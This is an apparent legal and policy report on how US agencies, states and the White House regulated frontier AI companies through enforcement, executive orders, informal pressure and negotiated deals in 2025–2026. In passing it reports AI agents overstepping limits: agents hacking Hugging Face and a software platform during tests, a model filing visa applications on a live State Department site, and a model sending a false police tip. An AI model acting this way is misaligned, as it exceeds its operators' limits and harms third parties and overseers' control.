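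Two of the FTC's five commissioners dissented from the Rytr order. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, argued that the FTC should not treat an AI tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. Ferguson later became chairman, and in July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the order on 22 December 2025, concluding that the original complaint had not shown a violation.

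In the Rytr case, the FTC treated a product as unlawful and then, within fifteen months, as lawful. The statute had not changed, and no court ruled on the FTC's theory either time. Companies planning similar products get firmer guidance from the FTC's general rule against fake reviews, adopted in 2024 after public comment, than from the Rytr case.

### Coinbase and the refusal to make rules

The best-known recent example of regulation by enforcement comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. It brought more than 100 crypto cases between 2021 and 2024, under chairman Gary Gensler. Most depended on whether a digital token was a security. Courts decide this with a test from a 1946 case, which treats a sale as a securities sale if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from other people's efforts. Gensler maintained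 that this test was clear and that crypto companies did not want to comply. The companies replied that the SEC's rules for stockbrokers and exchanges were unworkable for digital tokens.

Coinbase, a crypto exchange, asked the SEC in July 2022 to write rules for digital assets. In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase for running an unregistered exchange, and that December the SEC refused the request in a short letter. Coinbase challenged the refusal under the APA. In *Coinbase v. SEC* (2025), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia found the SEC's explanation inadequate and ordered a better one, but declined to make the agency write rules. Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote in a concurrence that the old rules fit crypto poorly and that the SEC's approach raised serious problems of fair notice.

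In March 2024 the judge in the SEC's suit against Coinbase let most of the case proceed and rejected the company's argument that it had lacked fair notice. The SEC, under new leadership, dropped the suit in February 2025.

An AI developer could use the same method by asking the FTC for a rule on testing AI agents that can hack, then challenging a poorly explained refusal in court. It would probably gain little, since Coinbase waited two and a half years for a judgment that entitled it only to a better explanation, and a change of administration helped it more than the judgment did.

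### The FTC probe of frontier developers

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation also covers METR, a research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse incidents involving their agents.

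The FTC sent the first civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. As of 4 November the agency had announced no formal action against either company, according to *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026).

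The FTC could bring a case under its statute for deception or unfairness. To prove deception, it must show that a company misled reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies said about safety with what they knew. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. That is harder to show for the Hugging Face break-in, because the direct victim was another company and it is unclear whether any consumer lost anything.

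Ferguson has said that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots cause. According to Infobae, he also said that reviews of the logs showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, companies will find it harder to blame the incidents on unforeseeable machine behaviour. But he said this in September, before the FTC had demanded the companies' documents.

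Anthropic argues that the government singles it out. In its stock market listing document, it warned investors of disproportionate government scrutiny and said that the probe could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi 2026) says the demand for testimony appears to confirm the warning about scrutiny. This evidence is weak, because staff at other companies also received demands and listing documents normally include every risk the lawyers can think of. Still, Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the President can dismiss him at will. A company in a dispute with the White House therefore has some reason to doubt that the FTC decides such matters independently.

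### State attorneys general against chatbot companies

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Florida's sued OpenAI in June. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The eight states coordinated but filed separately in their own courts because they want local juries to hear the cases, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*.

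The states mostly rely on consumer protection statutes that do not mention AI. Arizona's claims are typical:

- OpenAI made false statements about safety, human oversight and suitability for teenagers.
- It hid design choices, such as flattery and a humanlike manner, that make users dependent on ChatGPT.
- It sold an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
- It offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
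- It failed to secure its test environments and concealed the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

OpenAI replies that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and in August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It also says it wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This is a version of the complaint about regulation by enforcement, and it is partly fair, because a court order would bind OpenAI but leave a competitor with the same design free to continue. But a company does not need a new rule to know that it must not lie about its product, so the objection is weak against the deception claims if the states can prove them.

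The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have not gone that far. A judge would have to decide what counts as alignment and how to prove it, and researchers disagree on both. A ban on research is also an unusual remedy for misleading customers. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach defends suing now by saying that the states will not "hold our breath" for Congress.

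A settlement is more likely than such an order, and it could still be large. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its platforms (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

### What California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI

In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California won safety commitments from OpenAI without suing it. OpenAI began as a charity, which still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. To raise more money, OpenAI wanted to turn that business into a conventional company in which investors could own shares. State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to stop one from giving away its assets or abandoning its purpose. Delaware had jurisdiction because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California because OpenAI operated and held assets there. OpenAI also faced a deadline,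 because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made part of its funding conditional on a restructuring by the end of the year.

After more than a year of inquiries and negotiation, Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta announced in October 2025 that they would not oppose the plan. In return OpenAI accepted these terms, among others:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the new company.
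- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop it from releasing a model.
- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it.

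SB 53 gives no outside body the power to halt a release, so the two officials obtained something California's legislature had not enacted, and they did so faster than legislatures usually act. But they could bargain only because OpenAI was a charity, and they had no similar leverage over Google, Meta or xAI. The public had no formal chance to comment on a draft, and no court reviewed whether the terms were adequate.

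Critics also doubted the committee's independence, because most of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board too. The power to stop a release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. California has since sued OpenAI over AI agents that hacked a software platform.

### The order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and it made states with such laws ineligible for part of a $42 billion federal broadband programme. It also directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful answers.

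The administration argues for a single national standard on the grounds that a developer cannot sensibly train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state ends up setting the rule for the whole country. It also shares Schruers' concern for small businesses, and it believes that the United States is in a race with China and that state rules slow the country down. In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* (2025), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, adds the democratic argument that if Congress does nothing, Californian legislators govern 300 million Americans who never consented to their laws.

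Frazier concludes that Congress must therefore act, and the constitutional argument supports that conclusion. The Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties are supreme over state law. A presidential order is none of these, so it cannot displace state law on its own. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts obey an international judgment by sending a memorandum to his attorney general, even though the United States was obligated under international law to comply. The December order does not claim to cancel any state law directly, so it relies on lawsuits and funding.

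The funding condition has a similar weakness. Congress can attach conditions to federal money if it states them clearly, but the executive cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorise. A federal appeals court ruled against Trump on this ground in 2018 after he tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. But the government can argue that the broadband statute gives the Commerce Department discretion over money left after the networks are built. A state that needs the money may comply before a court decides.

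Attorneys general from both parties oppose federal preemption of state law. A group of 26 wrote to Congress in September 2026 asking for federal safety testing and incident reporting, but also for a ban on preemption, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

### The constitutional theories

To argue that federal law preempts a state AI law, a challenger must find a federal statute that conflicts with it, and Congress has passed none on frontier AI. On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed its own statute against deception. It reasoned that a state law against algorithmic discrimination can force a developer to alter truthful output, and so to deceive users in breach of federal law. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Courts are likely to give the FTC's opinion little weight.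 In 2009, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, made in the introduction to a rule, that its drug labelling rules displaced state lawsuits.

The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states. Courts infer from this a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, under which states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade far more than local benefits justify. SB 53 applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and several of the largest are based there. Challenges under the doctrine also became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

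**The First Amendment.** A law that makes companies publish statements compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. States can usually require factual, uncontroversial information about a product, such as its ingredients. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that the framework required by SB 53 similarly forces it to give opinions on catastrophic risk, a disputed subject. California could answer that the developer chooses its own safety measures and only has to describe them. The First Amendment theory is probably the most serious of the three for a disclosure law.

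### Results in court

| State law | Challenger and main theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655, on election deepfakes on large platforms | X and others; preemption by a 1996 federal statute that protects websites | Judge struck it down in August 2025 |
| California AB 2013, on disclosure of training data | xAI; First Amendment and loss of trade secrets | Judge refused to block it in March 2026 |
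| Colorado SB 24-205, on algorithmic discrimination | xAI and the Justice Department; First Amendment and equal protection | No ruling; Colorado replaced the law |
| Minnesota HF 1606, on AI that makes fake nude images | xAI; First Amendment | Judge refused to block it in September 2026; appeal court blocked it temporarily in October |

The preemption argument succeeded in the first case because Congress had passed a relevant statute.

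The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law on 24 April 2026. The federal government had never before joined a suit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The department mainly argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because a developer that has to prevent unequal outcomes between groups must take race and sex into account when it builds a model. It also objected that the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The main argument differs from the three theories above. A court might have accepted it, but it would not help against SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, which deal with catastrophic risk.

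Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to suspend enforcement, and a judge approved the pause within hours, as Cole reports in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law that relies mainly on giving people notice. The administration got much of what it wanted without a judgment. It is uncertain how much the lawsuit contributed, because Colorado had already delayed the original law once and its legislators were considering a rewrite before the Justice Department joined the suit.

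xAI's Minnesota suit has produced little law on free speech so far. The trial judge refused to block the ban mainly because xAI had waited almost three months and then sued days before it took effect, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The appeal court then blocked the ban temporarily on 2 October, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

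In October 2026, the attorney general merged the Task Force into a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters and also coordinates prosecutions of people who misuse AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. No court appears to have ruled on a challenge to any of the three state frontier laws.

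## Executive orders, informal pressure and negotiated agreements

Like most executive orders, the December 2025 order on state AI laws instructed federal officials and required nothing of any AI company. When officials lack the power to require something of a company, they can still ask for it or offer something in return. The government tried all three approaches with frontier developers in 2026. Trump signed an order in June, his officials persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 later that month, and six companies signed an accord in September.

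### What the President can require of a company

An executive order binds a private company only if a statute lets the President, or an official acting for him, command private parties. Without such a statute, the President can use the government's power as a customer. In July 2025 Trump directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A developer can avoid that condition by not selling to the government. Courts also limit such conditions. Several appeals courts refused to enforce President Biden's order that federal contractors vaccinate their staff against COVID-19, because a statute about efficient purchasing did not authorise a public health measure.

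The Defense Production Act lets the President collect information from companies. It also lets him require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime. In 2020 Trump used the Act to make General Motors build ventilators. A similar order could make an AI developer serve the Department of War first. It is less clear that the government could demand a version of a model that the developer does not offer, because Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply.

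The Act is poorly suited to keeping a model off the market. The President may use its priority and allocation powers to control the general civilian distribution of a material only if he finds that the material is scarce and critical, and that the country cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. A developer can give another customer access to a model without taking it away from the Pentagon, so the government could more plausibly call the computing power that runs the model scarce than the model itself.

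The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies once the President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat. He can then block, prohibit or restrict certain foreign-related transactions, as National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026) explains. He could probably use it to stop a developer from serving customers in a hostile country, but not to stop a sale between two Americans in which no foreigner has an interest. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that the exemption also covers a chatbot's answers.

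### The tariff ruling

*Learning Resources v. Trump* is the Supreme Court's main recent ruling on the limits of a President's power under an emergency statute. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every trading partner. The statute lets the President "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Court held, in an opinion by Chief Justice Roberts, that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The vote was six to three. According to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court relied mainly on the difference between regulating imports and using the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

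Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for powers of great significance. The administration had argued that the doctrine does not apply to emergencies or foreign affairs. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that Roberts rejected this argument and suggested that courts should be sceptical when a President cites an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion. The three Democratic appointees thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case. A court hearing a challenge to an emergency order on AI would therefore have a binding decision on tariffs, but no majority opinion on emergencies in general.

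The ruling leaves the President's power to block foreign transactions intact. A ban on serving Chinese customers would be closer to the text of IEEPA than a fee on each foreign subscription, which would look like a tax. The case also shows that companies may wait a long time for a remedy, since importers had paid tariffs for about a year when the Court ruled. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a new tariff under a 1974 trade law, which caps such tariffs at 15% and lets them last 150 days unless Congress extends them.

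### The orders of 2023 and 2026

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Most of its provisions assigned tasks to federal departments, such as writing guidelines for testing models. Private developers' main duty was to report large training runs, which the Commerce Department's BIS tried to make a regular requirement under the Defense Production Act. The order set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Another provision, based on IEEPA, told the department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The department proposed rules for both requirements but had finished neither when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

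Seventeen months later Trump signed an order of his own on frontier models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". It uses a classified benchmark. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers, which would work in three steps:

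1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* instead describes them as running up to public release. A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) attributes the delay in signing to pushback from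 industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser.

PPC Land calls the underlying logic of the Biden and Trump orders identical, because both are meant to let the government see powerful models before the public does. Biden's order required developers to provide information about a model, including test results, but not to hand over the model for testing. Under Trump's order, the government seeks access to the model itself, but developers may decline. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as authority for a ban, but the clause does not stop them from using another law, and Commerce sent Anthropic the export-control letter on Fable 5 later the same month.

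The order is public, as Fuller requires, but its central threshold is secret. The government has a fair reason for this, because publishing a test of hacking ability would reveal to attackers what the NSA looks for. But developers must therefore ask the NSA whether their models are covered, and they cannot check the answer. The order also includes the standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

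### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

In June 2026, before the 60 days for designing the framework had run out, officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers at first. OpenAI had been showing them the model for a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials early in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had then raised concerns. On 26 June OpenAI announced the model and opened it to about 20 partners.

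Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI only informed officials. TechSpot reports that the administration approved customers case by case. The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* reports that OpenAI executives said the company sends the government a list and receives feedback, and that the criteria for approval are unclear. Axios reports that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer.

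The administration had a serious argument for the delay. It said a staggered release would let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and foreign governments could use the model. The delay was meant to last weeks, and withdrawing a model after an attack can't undo the attack. No federal statute gave officials a public procedure for reviewing the release of such a model, so a request was the quickest way to get a delay.

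A company has reasons to accept such a request even if no official threatens it. The federal government awards contracts, grants export licences, reviews mergers, decides whom to investigate and can withhold support for the company's next release. Officials don't have to mention these powers, because the company's lawyers already know about them. OpenAI was helping to design the June order's framework, and refusing might have reduced its influence over rules it would have to follow. It could also see that a competitor, Anthropic, had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks earlier after the government's letter.

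OpenAI said it agreed to the limited preview because it was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders who need them. Altman called the process "not optimal" but added that the government was doing a good job overall in a difficult situation. Outsiders cannot easily tell from these remarks whether OpenAI really agreed, complied reluctantly, or did some of each.

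That uncertainty is also a legal problem. A written order has a date, a signature and usually a stated legal basis that a judge can examine. When a company complies with a request, the only record may be notes of a meeting, and courts must decide whether officials persuaded the company or coerced it. OpenAI also had little reason to sue over a delay it expected to end within weeks. The customers left off the list had no hearing and may never learn why they were excluded.

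Companies could refuse to give the government early access to their models, at least for a time. Engadget, citing *The New York Times*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were providing access before the June order. Meta was the only holdout, and officials were urging it to join.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord describes four layers of control that each company should have:

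- internal controls that monitor a model during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord is not legally binding. It imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can decide what its auditor examines. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but until then no law requires signatories to keep their promise to hire an auditor.

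The pact's promise is also weakly worded. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and use "will" only for meeting regularly to set standards. Its analysis comes from a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies. The FTC can sue a company that misleads its customers about safety, but a belief about what companies should do is hard to prove false. A company that advertised an outside audit it never had would be easier to sue.

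Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised its "self-policing". Defenders of this approach can say that developers understand their systems better than officials do, and that a law prescribing every safeguard would soon be outdated. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, accepts that self-regulation can be effective but adds that safety and public trust will also require collaboration with the government.

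Five days after the signing, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group is to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It also set up a working group on the accord. According to a White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

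By then the officials were asking for more than the accord contains. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026) notes that the accord does not require notifying regulators or set a deadline for doing so, and that no federal law requires such reports. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. The Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". On 17 October Clayton cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

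On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on reporting incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or safeguards. The incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, and developers can also report near misses. The guidance is far broader than SB 53, which generally requires an injury or a serious catastrophic risk. However, developers cannot be fined for ignoring the guidance, while a Californian developer can be fined for ignoring SB 53.

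Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows that a reporting duty would have limits too. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a deadline that started at discovery would have shortened it very little.

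Hoefer also points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. The Super Intelligence Force adds to this legal risk because one of its leaders is Ferguson, whose FTC is investigating several of the same companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the group is considering how existing liability laws could apply to these companies. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to report no more than it must.

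### Chip sales to China and the stake in Intel

The accord required little of its signatories. Three earlier deals with chip companies involved money or shares, and in each the government held something the company needed.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308. Officials said in July that they would grant the licences, and in August the companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales, down from the 20% Trump said he had first asked for.

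The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control statute forbids fees for considering a licence application. The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, and that sales would keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. Critics replied that if the chips were too dangerous to sell, a 15% payment did not reduce the risk. No court ruled on the merits, since the companies wanted the licences and few others could show the injury needed to sue.

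The administration later found a firmer legal basis. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 in China in return for a 25% share. The next month he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under a 1962 trade law. The government collects it when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States on their way to China. The tariff serves much the same purpose as the private arrangement, but it is a published charge under a statute that *Learning Resources* did not address.

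Intel's deal began with public pressure. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his links to China. Tan met Trump four days later. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares for $8.9 billion. Most of that money came from grants for chip factories that Congress had funded but Intel had not yet received. The administration argued that taxpayers should share in the profits of a company they subsidise, but the statute that created the grant programme did not clearly provide for taking shares in return. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

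### Regulation by deal

The legal scholars Steven Davidoff and David Zaring described an earlier version of this approach in *Regulation by Deal* (2009), a study of the American response to the 2008 financial crisis. Officials negotiated with institutions one at a time and wrote few general rules. By structuring each rescue as a transaction, they could test the limits of old statutes and act within days. Legal limits still shaped the deals, but banks could not tell from any regulation whether the government would rescue them. In March 2008, officials helped JPMorgan buy the investment bank Bear Stearns. In September they let Lehman Brothers fail, and a day later they lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for nearly 80% of its equity.

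That October, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to a meeting with their regulators and asked the banks to accept government investment. Some of the banks did not think they needed it. According to the officials' talking points, regulators would require a reluctant bank to take the money anyway. All nine banks formally agreed and signed that day.

Deals were defensible in 2008 because a bank run can destroy a bank within days. A model that can find flaws in critical software may create a similar emergency, and OpenAI's limited release took effect while the June order's framework was still unfinished. Urgency is a much weaker argument for the stake in Intel, whose decline had lasted years. Deals can also fit the particular case. For example, officials could end the restriction on GPT-5.6 once testing satisfied them, without amending a rule that covered everyone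 else.

Developers may also share more in private talks than they would in a public rulemaking. The June order protects their confidential information and intellectual property, and the NSA can discuss threats it could not describe in the Federal Register. The government still needs staff who can use what it learns. Delo puts the yearly budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

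Private rules also favour the companies that help to write them. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House to settle how the government would handle frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the government kept the resulting framework private. A small laboratory could therefore face the same officials without knowing what its larger competitors had agreed to. The government could publish the procedure, including the steps, the deadlines and the way to contest a decision, while keeping the hacking tests secret.

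A court may review a deal too late to help anyone. AIG's largest shareholder sued over the government's 2008 rescue of the company. In 2015 a judge found that the government had taken the shares illegally but awarded no damages, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the rescue. An appeals court threw out the claim in 2017, ruling that it belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to sue.

Officials can also change the terms quickly. Within nine months the government restricted Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China, agreed to allow them for 15% of the revenue, and offered to allow a better chip for 25%. Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. The White House Accord would be even easier to abandon, because a signatory can stop complying without permission and the next President would have nothing to revoke. The Intel stake is harder to reverse because the government must find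 buyers for its shares. Until it does, it owns part of a company whose competitors it also regulates.

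## How courts have judged state action against single companies

A company that sues over government action against it may argue that no law authorised the action, that officials gave it no chance to respond, that they had too little evidence, or that they were punishing it for its speech. Few of the leading cases concern AI, but their rules would apply to an order against an AI company.

### No legal authority: the steel mills

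In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared the army would run short of weapons, and on 8 April he ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three on 2 June that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it. The companies got their mills back, and the workers then went on strike for about seven weeks.

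Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done about them:

- If Congress has authorised the action, the President's power is at its greatest. A challenger must usually show that the action violates a constitutional right or exceeds the power of the whole federal government.
- If Congress has been silent, the President has only his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend on events.
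- If Congress has forbidden the action, expressly or by implication, the President's power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson thought Congress had ruled out the steel seizure by providing other ways to handle strikes. The dissenters stressed the emergency and noted that Truman had reported to Congress at once and offered to follow its decision. The Court has since been more flexible. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it let the President suspend American companies' claims against Iran as part of a deal to free hostages. No statute expressly allowed this, but Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

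If a President ordered a model off the American market without a statute authorizing the order, the government would probably argue that Congress had been silent. The developer could answer that Congress has no history of accepting such orders. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen the developer's case, because a President who bypassed its procedure for restricting a model would be defying Congress.

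### No chance to respond: Ralls

Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in March 2012. The sites were in or near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, objected. That September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects and remove what it had built. The government did not show Ralls the evidence against it.

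The statute behind the order bars courts from reviewing the President's decision. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure under the Constitution. Ralls already owned the projects, so the government could not take them away without due process. The government had to tell Ralls what action it was considering, show the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but could keep the classified evidence secret. The judges did not consider whether the wind farms threatened national security.

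Ralls won a chance to answer the evidence almost two years after the order, but not the right to keep the wind farms. The parties settled in 2015. A hearing helps most when officials have made a factual mistake that the company can correct, such as misunderstanding what a model's safeguards block. *Ralls* is also more useful to a company defending something it already has than to one still waiting for a licence.

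### Too little evidence: Xiaomi

On 14 January 2021, the Department of Defense put the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". An executive order barred Americans from buying shares in companies on the list. Xiaomi sued under the APA, and Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the designation on 12 March.

The statute covered companies owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military or government. The department relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI, and on an award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received from the Chinese government. Contreras replied that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award. He also doubted that the matter was urgent, because the department had not used its power to make the list for almost twenty years.

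The department removed Xiaomi from the list in May 2021, which was all the company had asked for. But Xiaomi's argument depended on the APA's requirement that an agency support its decision with evidence and reasons, and companies can seldom use that requirement to challenge export controls.

### Threats against speech: Bantam Books, Vullo and Murthy

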